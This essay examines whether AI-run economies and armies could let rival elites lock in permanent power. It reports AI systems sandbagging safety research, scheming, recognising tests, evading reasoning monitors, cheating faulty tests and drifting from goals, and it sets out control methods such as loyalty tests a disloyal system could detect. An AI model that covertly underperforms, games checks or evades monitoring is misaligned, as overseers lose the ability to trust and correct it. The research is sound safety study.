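# Rival elites with automated economies and armies: could their contest for the future become permanent?

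## The scenarios and the meaning of lock-in

Rulers and owners have always depended on the many people who staff factories, ministries, police forces and armies, and who can strike, resign, desert or refuse an order. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end that dependence by letting an elite, meaning a few officials, company heads or owners, run production, administration and armed force with machines alone. Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI disagree about whether an elite would keep control for good, and about what would happen if there were several elites, each with its own automated economy and army. An automated army can fight and police without human soldiers who might refuse orders.

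### An illustrative scenario

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar tells a story of how a small group might come to rule the United States. The companies in the story are fictional, and Hadshar calls it very stylised.

The scenario begins in 2029, when a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do. Each improved system helps build the next, so progress speeds up sharply. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Within months, Apex's competitors, some of them Chinese, start their own. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake America, so it puts all American AI development under Project Fortress, a classified programme with an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats, but the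 security systems, data analysis and AI advisers it supplies to the council turn out to matter more.

By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and put China ahead. Those models run on Apex technology and are biased towards Apex's interests, too subtly for weaker systems to detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get a persuasive case for it, since most of the advisers are also Apex or Paradox products. The president's proposal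 is quietly dropped.

By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox control the systems that draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. They could seize the council outright and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to because every major decision already goes their way.

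This is technocratic rule in the sense that the Apex executives owe their position to their control of the technical systems that everyone else has to work through. The term usually means government by experts, but expertise isn't what keeps these executives in power. An owner who understood nothing about machine learning could rule this way for as long as the systems obeyed, and the best engineer in the country could not do it without access to them. Officials can rule this way too. Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours describes a head of state who pushes for government and military AI to be loyal to them personally instead of to the law, and a chief executive who plants secret loyalties in one generation of AI systems, which then build the same loyalties into the next.

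The interview describes a looser version of the story with more players. Several companies and states with powerful AI compete for advantage, mostly by turning public opinion against their opponents and striking deals. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by the big technology companies, voters without jobs back whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment. Hadshar treats the outcome as a spectrum. In the extreme case, a handful of people control the world's important political decisions. In milder ones, power passes to a fairly broad set of organisations and elections no longer matter much.

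All these scenarios assume that the machines are capable enough to replace people and that they obey. The usual name for that capability is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long study of whether AI could make a social order last for millions of years, uses the term for AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lukas Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters that "all tasks" means all the tasks that matter for lock-in, so AI could meet the definition even if humans were still better at some unrelated job. The three do not think their arguments need superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. Human-level AI labour in huge quantities would already be a large change, because large organisations now have to convince many people that the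 work is good or at least acceptable. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

Whether AI systems obey their controllers depends on alignment, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals those controllers intend. A ruler who gives a misaligned system an army may lose control of that army. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote that nobody yet had a solution to the alignment problem, though they suspected that enough time and effort would produce one. If no solution is found and people keep building more capable systems anyway, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge instead of any human elite. Scenarios about elites therefore rest on the strong assumption that AI systems mostly do what their controllers want. Hadshar adds that doubt about alignment might itself deter a would-be ruler, since the AI could turn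 on them.

### Three end states

The Apex story ends in 2035, while the situation is still changing. It could settle in at least three ways: one group rules everything, a few rivals share a planet, or rivals hold separate regions of space.

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with just one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a shared moral code that people enforced on one another, provided it coordinated them tightly enough. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

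Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use a less demanding concept, the dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic superiority over everyone else, at least for a time. The main question for anyone who thinks a small group could rule permanently is whether such an institution could make its superiority last forever.

If no one gets that far ahead, a few elites might share the planet, each with its own territory, industry and automated army, and none able to command the others. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, allows for countries that stably keep a share of world power without becoming the sole hegemon, and for a perpetual balance of power if defence becomes much easier than attack.

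Rivals in space are a separate case because of the distances involved. A missile can cross the Earth in under an hour, while a ship to the nearest star would need more than four years even at the speed of light. In the simple story Hadshar sketches, this might favour whoever moves first. The leader would send out probes that no follower could catch, then keep the stars they reached because a star is easier to defend than to take. Hadshar says the actual story is a lot more complicated, because followers might use the delay to design faster probes, and it is uncertain whether defenders would have the advantage at a star, let alone across a whole solar system or galaxy.

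A divided order is one in which several elites, on one planet or many, each hold territory or resources and none rules the others. Whether elites form a divided order or head separate singletons depends on whether they can reach one another. On Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach. But many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. Rival elites who kept spreading outwards might therefore end up heading separate singletons without any of them having defeated the others.

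These labels don't indicate how long an outcome would last. Rivals might share the planet for only ten years before going to war. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed in a way that let it prevent internal challengers from emerging.

### Extreme power concentration

Wealth and power are already unequal, so the scenarios need a test for when concentration becomes a different sort of problem. Stead and Hobbs propose one in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Concentration is extreme when AI lets a single actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that disempowerment becomes structurally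 entrenched, meaning that the order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).

So there are three parts: acquiring power, disempowering the majority, and entrenchment.

An actor can acquire the power through better software. A laboratory or country might build up a lead gradually, gain one quickly in an intelligence explosion, or take control suddenly by hacking other people's systems. Another route is through hardware, where control is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures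 show who makes and owns the hardware, but they are weaker evidence of who decides what runs on it, since chip makers and cloud companies sell to customers who compete with one another. An actor might also combine AI that others have with an advantage they lack, such as a government's large security apparatus.

Such power meets the definition only if the majority loses out because of it. People might lose political power through a coup or corporate capture of governing bodies. They might also lose their income from work, come under automated surveillance and policing, or rely on information controlled by somebody else for their view of the world.

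In their discussion of entrenchment, the part that bears on permanence, Stead and Hobbs list what has loosened rulers' grip in the past and consider how AI might remove it. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them, and loyal AI systems could take over those jobs. Ordinary people have been able to withhold labour, military service and everyday cooperation. Challenges from rival countries or companies have often led to changes of leadership, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI might prevent this. Leaders die and societies change their minds, but an AI system's values might stay the same indefinitely. A society might also come to rely on AI so heavily that no alternative remains. Stead and Hobbs do not try to estimate how strong any of these mechanisms would be.

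By 2035 in the Apex story, the executives have acquired the power and most Americans have lost theirs. Whether the executives' power is entrenched is harder to judge. They filter nearly everything that people read and hear, which makes organised resistance unlikely. But the Chinese projects were only months behind in 2029, and Hadshar reports nothing about the rest of the world except that it stagnated. Six years of events can't show that nobody will ever reverse them. A coup in one country would also fall short, according to Hadshar, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Whoever captured one institution would still be far from controlling all of those decisions.

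The definition also leaves open whether the actors cooperate. "A small group of actors" could be a junta, a cartel or a set of enemies.

### What lock-in means

Stead and Hobbs note that other writers often call entrenchment "lock-in". Roughly, lock-in is the point after which an important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to turn out differently. Exact definitions vary, so the same world can be locked in under one definition and open under another.

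The philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when "key aspects of the future of the civilization" are "almost impossible to change". In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". That might mean extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Ord's dystopias include worlds that a small group enforces on everyone else and worlds that people do not want but cannot coordinate to leave.

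Whether change is impossible depends on whose options count. Suppose engineers give an AI system the goal of preserving a certain constitution and put it in charge of the police. The system could rewrite the constitution, but it never will. Change is possible if the AI's options count, but close to impossible if only the citizens' options do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rejected Ord's definition because of cases like this. MacAskill makes the same complaint in the Forethought essay, that in some of the central cases the people in power could change their views and alter society but won't.

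Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability. In a made-up example, ten constitutions each have a 10% chance of governing the world a million years from now. If a war ends with two of them at 49% each and the other eight sharing the remaining 2%, lock-in has occurred, although nobody can say which of the two will prevail. In one of their own examples, lock-in happens without a ruler, when many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

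They worry most about what they call global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. They would apply the term to anything that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is, even if it ends before civilisation does.

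Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in using a "pseudo-objective" probability, not the uncertainty of the people alive at the time. This probability is the forecast of an observer who had seen the histories of millions of similar civilisations but still had to treat things like the weather as random. A regime may therefore be doomed while its subjects think it permanent, or locked in while they still hope to overthrow it. One drawback is that nobody can make that forecast. Another, which they acknowledge, is that the definition puts a ruler who rashly fixes a first guess at the ideal society in the same class as a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to.

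Finnveden gave Future Matters a shorter definition, in which a property of the world is locked in if it is very probable that it will hold for a very large amount of time. This wording is sometimes attributed to the newsletter's editors, Stafforini and van der Merwe, but it is Finnveden's. Unlike the longer definition, the shorter one makes lock-in depend on persistence. In the example with the two constitutions, neither one is locked in by this definition, since each has slightly less than an even chance. "One of these two will govern" is locked in, so the result depends on how broadly one describes the property.

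In the Forethought essay, MacAskill objects to using persistence as the test for lock-in because some futures can be locked in even as they keep changing. A society might be trapped in a cycle of boom and bust. Or either the United States or China might become the global hegemon after someone creates aligned superintelligence. The hegemon's way of governing might then change dramatically, but which of the two countries it was could still matter for the very long run. A strict test of persistence misses such cases, and loosening it to include them would count too much else as lock-in.

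MacAskill thinks the definition in terms of uncertainty is the best available, but it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good one should expect the future to be. This term lets one ask how much an event shapes the long run without setting a threshold.

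Jess Riedel, a physicist who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, gave an earlier account of lock-in in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). It starts from an AGI that can fix its own goals permanently. If such an AGI is a singleton, meaning a single agency at the top, and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates on Earth. Value drift, meaning unplanned change over time in what a person, institution or AI system aims at, would undo the lock-in. Riedel gives a sufficient condition, which does not rule out values becoming fixed in some other way.

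Contributors to this literature have been uneasy about its enormous time spans. Holden Karnofsky relied on the possibility of societies that stay stable for billions of years in a series of essays about AI. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named this as one of the two weakest points in the series. He called the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided a much fuller argument about whether such stability is feasible, but little on how likely it is.

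Lock-in can also happen gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a dominant actor that first invests in enough stability to last a few decades, then uses those decades to secure a few hundred years, and so on. Its members might become surer of their values along the way, until they were very unlikely ever to abandon them, without there being an identifiable year in which this became true. A lock-in trajectory is a course of events that makes lock-in likely although it has not yet happened. If lock-in is a fall in uncertainty, being on such a trajectory differs only in degree from having reached its end. In the first decades, the dominant actor could still fall out with its allies or change its mind about the project, and the long-run future would be open again.

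## The view that a small group could rule permanently

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that a ruler could get through those early decades and then stay in power for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims, all conditional on AGI existing. People could preserve very detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that would faithfully pursue those values until something outside stopped them or the values implied that they should stop. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if those who held most of the world's wealth and military power agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

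The goal could be almost anything. Their examples include keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons of mass destruction and honouring a particular religion. Another example, and the one that fits an elite, is an institution that always does what a particular group of people would have wanted. A few goals would not work, such as those that count lock-in itself as bad.

Some other views of the far future hold that the outcome is more or less settled already, because humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, evolution will turn intelligent life into whatever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection will bring everyone to the same goal. Another view is that the outcome will never be settled, because nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the outcome is open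 now but could become fixed fairly soon, in any of many ways.

The argument rests on two large assumptions. One is that people have solved alignment, at least well enough for the institution to produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes. The other is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and is trying to keep it. Because the argument starts after the struggle for power is over, it gives no reason to think a particular company or government would win, and it does not cover two rivals of similar strength who both have loyal AI systems.

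### Storing a goal

For most of history, the best way for rulers to bind their successors was to write instructions down, but writing preserves too little of what the writer thought. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral problems that new technologies have raised.

The most direct way to answer such questions would be whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a person's brain in software. A ruler could leave an emulation behind for later officials to consult. If emulation proves too hard, an AGI could spend a long time with the founders, learning how they want their principles to apply in odd cases. It could also keep a huge amount of data about them to help predict what they would have said about situations that never came up.

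The stored mind has to survive small hardware faults, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt between one inspection and the next, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies go bad:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to go bad, and the probability is about 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or 0.001%.

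Even a 0.001% chance adds up over a long enough time. If yearly inspections repaired the bad copies, a set of five would lose its majority about ten times in a million years. A set of nine would have roughly a 1% chance of losing it at least once in that time. With 21 copies, the chance of a failure in a trillion years would be about 0.003%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman aren't troubled by such long time spans here because the cost grows in proportion to the number of copies while the risk falls exponentially.

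Error-correcting codes can protect information more efficiently than plain copying. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that such codes can make errors in long messages as rare as one likes while lengthening the messages only by a small constant factor. Calculations also need protection, because a mistake in one step can spoil all the later ones. Engineers normally run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes about *w* log *w* steps, which is manageable even when *w* is huge. These methods require the machine to store discrete numbers, as nearly all AI systems now do.

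They also require the errors to be independent. If each inspection period carries a 0.1% chance of some event that ruins every copy at once, the risk per period can't fall below 0.1%, however many copies there are. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys all the copies inside it, so the institution would spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Independence is a fair assumption for stray hardware faults, but it is much less safe when the copies are minds that read the same arguments and might all be persuaded by them.

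Spreading out the institution's machines and supplies would also protect them from natural disasters. Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century at around 1 in 10,000. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust could block out the sun for years and kill the plants that people depend on. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and no biological disease could infect it. Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, as the sun changes. A civilisation could outlast the planet by settling just a few nearby solar systems, though if it spread further, its colonies might be too far apart to communicate.

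### Replacing the people who could refuse

A ruler with a perfect record of his wishes still needs someone to carry them out. *AGI and Lock-in* describes AGI systems doing every job the institution needs to survive, from gathering intelligence and commanding troops to producing energy.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a system as aligned if it is good at furthering the institution's goal and fails only by accident, as when a careless clerk loses a file. If the institution can already absorb ordinary accidents, aligned systems are very unlikely to destroy it.

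The three writers expect newly designed AI to give a ruler more control than emulations of loyal people would, and to arrive sooner. Emulations would come with human goals built in, but people care about themselves, so a thousand copies of one loyal general would each want their own happiness. Humans also change their minds in ways an employer wouldn't want.

They also think that a ruler would have to solve only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem, since human-level systems would be enough. These systems could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could stop anyone from using unaligned competitors, and its engineers could spend as long as they liked studying how each system worked. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly either. A group might rather hand power once to an AI that mostly shared its values than pass it down through many human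 generations, losing some of those values each time.

### Keeping the goals from drifting

Error correction preserves the record of a goal, but the AI systems that act on it have to keep learning about the world. If engineers could keep a system's goals separate from its other knowledge, perhaps as a formula that scores outcomes, learning new facts would not change the goals. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, experience might sometimes shift its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman try to design an institution that would remain stable even if this happened.

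The main tool proposed is to reset the mind whenever a difficult or important question comes up. The institution would start a fresh copy of the original, which would have had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. Because a summary can slant a decision, the institution would start many copies, present the evidence to them in different orders and let them discuss the answer. A verdict that depended on the order would indicate a problem.

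Most work is more routine than this. The institution could reset systems with short tasks to a tested state after each one. An AI researcher or engineer might need months of accumulated knowledge, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. These supervisors would only need to understand enough to block anything catastrophic. Where drift was random, the institution could give the same question to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote.

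For a complicated goal, they lean towards central interpretation, in which a small set of trusted minds would decide what the goal meant and everyone else would have to want to follow those decisions. A system that met an unfamiliar case would ask these minds. If every system carried its own version of the goal, small differences might grow into conflicts. Centralisation creates a single point of failure, so they suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

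The institution would also keep testing its systems' loyalty. Testers could simulate a coup or some other crisis and see what a system did. They would be at least as capable as the system, so they should notice any flaw that might reveal the simulation. But a disloyal system could behave well until it met a situation that the testers cannot create. For example, the testers may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very large number, though a system shown the primes could check them quickly. It could wait for someone to show it the primes before misbehaving, because their appearance would mean that this was not a test. To guard against this, the institution could supervise a system closely whenever such an unusual input appears, and use transparency tools that read its internal computations. Strong enough tools might even let the testers edit its beliefs to see what it would do if it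 were sure that nobody was testing it.

If an argument kept changing the minds of everyone who heard it, the institution could refuse to consider it. It could halt philosophy altogether, or even technology, so that no new dilemmas arose. A muddled set of values could last indefinitely if nobody were allowed to examine it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would go this far. They also concede that serious philosophical inquiry might lead everyone to similar conclusions from very different starting points, in which case only institutions that refused to inquire could lock in different values. Some of these methods, such as constant resets, would raise severe ethical problems if the systems had morally important experiences.

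On balance, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

### Suppressing challengers

People whose work the institution does not need can harm it only by doing something destructive, not by stopping work. In principle the institution could get rid of them and fill the world with loyal AI systems, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this far more than stability would require. Assigning one AI to watch each person would be enough, and they think even that is excessive.

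They used 2022 prices to argue that an institution could afford constant, human-level surveillance of each individual. Renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they could do 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain. The world then had only enough chips to run a few million such systems. But computing had historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper every decade, and AGI would probably speed this up while making the world much richer. They concluded that the surveillance would take only a small fraction of what such an economy could produce.

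At $10 an hour, watching one person around the clock costs about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, seven times what the world produced in 2022. If prices had kept falling at historical rates, the $10 would have dropped to between $1 and $5 by 2026. Actual rents were in that range by 2025, when cloud companies typically charged $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, the A100's successor, which alone does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At $3 an hour, watching everyone would cost about $210 trillion a year, still nearly twice world output.

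So the estimate holds for the far richer economy they have in mind, but not yet for today's. Another hundredfold drop in price would cut the cost to about $2 trillion. A ruler could also save a great deal by having simple software do most of the watching and using a capable system only when something looked odd.

Watching AI systems that are not loyal would be harder than watching people, because a less capable guard might not understand what a more capable system was doing. The institution might have to keep the best AI for itself and ban anything better.

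Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would have to control very little. It would have to stop anyone else from acquiring enough offensive or defensive military capability to end its dominance. It would also have to stop people from escaping into unclaimed regions of space and building up their strength there, unless it had already taken everything within reach. And it might have to stop the spread of ideas that could upset its AI systems or help somebody build weapons of mass destruction or a superior AI. They doubt that control over ideas would be necessary, since a population that believed in revolution still could not carry one out against loyal machines. People might even keep the vote and use it to change the system, if the institution's goals allowed that.

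They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack might do much more damage in a world under one central authority than in a world with many separate systems. An alien civilisation is the only challenger that surveillance could do nothing about, and it might already be stronger at first contact. The models they cite suggest that nobody on Earth will see one for probably billions of years.

### Feasible and likely

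Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered the arguments about storing goals and suppressing challengers solid, but were less certain that AI systems could be aligned and stay aligned. They knew of no credible objection to total stability, but could not show that they had identified and ruled out every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and so some new technology, and would leave more time for aliens or unexpected physics to disrupt it. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

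That 20% is the chance that trillion-year stability is *feasible*. The three barely try to estimate the chance that anybody will bring it about, and they accept that almost nobody might want to create an institution that its own founders could not later change.

They do list reasons for wanting a stable state. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence over the future. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom, and many groups might agree to ban weapons that could end civilisation. After AGI, the world might be so rich that stability would cost little by comparison. They also mention that a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state would add up over time.

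Proponents of this view suggest that rulers might make their power permanent without aiming to. If minds ran much faster than human ones, many wars and shifts of power could happen in a single year. Rulers who only wanted to stay safe and powerful for the rest of their lives would then need institutions far more stable than any today. Once they had built those, making them last many times longer might take little extra effort. Values might even stabilise without special effort if people stopped ageing, technology stopped producing surprises, and AI served every goal equally well.

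### Evidence on goal drift

The least certain step is whether a system that keeps learning will keep its goals, and researchers can now study this in real AI. Most of the experiments use agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The tests are short, and the models are commercial products not built to last for centuries. The experiments can't settle what a ruler with unlimited time could achieve, but they do provide some evidence about how well resets, votes and supervision deal with the kinds of drift that occur in practice.

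In 2025, AI agents commonly drifted from their assigned goals. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tracked agents through records more than 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). All the agents tended to stray further from their instructions when a task was long and something kept pushing them towards another goal. This seemed to happen partly because agents increasingly copied patterns in their own records as the records grew.

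*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and newer models in a simulation from the earlier work, in which an agent has to maximise a hedge fund's profit under pressure from news and messages to cut emissions. Over thirty steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, while every newer model held to it apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Two models that had been steady on their own, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before acting resisted more, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the tests.

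In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions after fifteen steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. These agents were following their recent history rather than their instructions. That would also be a problem for a ruler who wanted an AI to keep its original goal, because if the AI's recent behaviour had strayed from that goal, its instructions might not bring it back.

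Whether a reset helps therefore depends on what the fresh copy reads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so that only code written to cheat the test could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time. The reset removed most of the effect, whereas in the hedge-fund experiments the successors received the full record and often adopted their predecessors' drift. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the advice in *AGI and Lock-in* to tell a fresh judge as little as possible.

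That advice has a drawback, because experience also makes agents useful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents based on seven models build up memories of harmless web tasks or household chores, then gave them harmful instructions. All seven became more likely to comply. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. When agents kept adding memories as they worked, the rate rose early and no model returned to its starting level. Filling the same space with longer instructions had little effect, so the increase came from the content of the memories, which included many examples of completing tasks and hardly any of holding back.

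Ordinary work made the agents refuse less often, which nobody had intended. A ruler might not mind soldiers who refuse less, but unintended changes in their behaviour are a problem. The models' weights, the numbers set during training, stayed the same throughout, so wiping the memories should undo the change, but it would also erase everything useful in them.

Majority votes look weaker than resets, because they depend on the voters being independent. In the experiments by Vaid, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% of agents in teams cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If five copies voted on whether to allow a forbidden shortcut, and each was as likely to approve it as these agents were to take it, a majority would approve it about 0.3% of the time at the 7% rate and more than 99% of the time at the 94% rate. Adding voters would make the second case worse. The agents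 wrote code and did not vote, so the figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that an institution should keep its copies apart until each has reached its own judgement. The discussions between copies that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend could spread an error as easily as correct it.

Honest agents could also reduce cheating by warning others. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the team had one cheater and nobody posted a warning. That number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. An AI reviewer let through just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate get away with cheating, so language models aren't necessarily susceptible to bad examples.

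None of these safeguards helps if the trusted original changes, which can happen whenever a developer trains a new model. In November 2026, the AI company OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on safety research without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that, on matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like research on making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such gap. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the sessions in which staff first noticed the problem. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, adds that the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards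 a model for good results. OpenAI could not establish why. It found no sign of a deliberate plan to hold back safety research and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation.

Developers do sometimes catch such changes before a model reaches the public. Digital Trends (2026), in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of an updated model because tests found it more capable but worse at staying within the limits that users set. *AGI and Lock-in* calls for this kind of screening.

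But screening depends on tests that models can't recognise as tests. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI described training that cut the rate at which its o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the improvement might partly reflect models getting better at recognising tests. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

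Transparency tools are supposed to fill this gap, but so far they fall well short of what a permanent ruler would want. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team studying the inner workings of models at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its original aim of understanding them fully, and now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools for inspecting their internal activity more urgent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit large resources could *eventually* develop highly transparent AGI. A few years of commercial research can't refute that, but a ruler who took power in the near future would have to govern for some time without such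 AGI.

The ruler could avoid many of these problems by never training another model. The testers would then always be as capable as the systems they tested, and engineers could spend centuries studying a single design. Only a ruler with no serious rivals could safely do this. An elite facing a rival's automated army would fall behind if it froze its technology, so it would have to keep building new models and risk that one of them would not share its goals.

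## The view that no elite's control would last

That dilemma contains the two main reasons to doubt that any elite would stay in power for good. Rivalry forces an elite to keep changing, and sooner or later a change or a rival could bring it down. An elite that hands more and more decisions to machines to keep up may also stop directing its economy and army, even if it still owns them. A defeated elite may simply be replaced by another, but people who lose control to their own AI systems may have no human successors.

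### Why regimes have fallen

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four things that have brought down governments, without claiming that the list is complete: foreign intervention, the death of rulers, new technology and rebellion. They want to show that the short lives of past regimes are weak evidence about regimes run by AGI. However, several of their arguments assume a unified world or a single dominant institution.

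Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

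Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that none of this would matter under a world government, which they think would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. That reply doesn't apply to an elite with armed rivals. Automation might protect such an elite from the loss of faith that Caplan describes, since loyal machines would do the party members' work. But it would still be in Japan's position, because it couldn't give up a weapon that its rivals were building.

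It is less clear how much the death of rulers matters. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when *AGI and Lock-in* came out, suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since Sandberg's figure measures how long a dictator rules, not how much the successor changes. If ending ageing would add only four years, dictators who were spared death from old age must usually lose power soon for some other reason.

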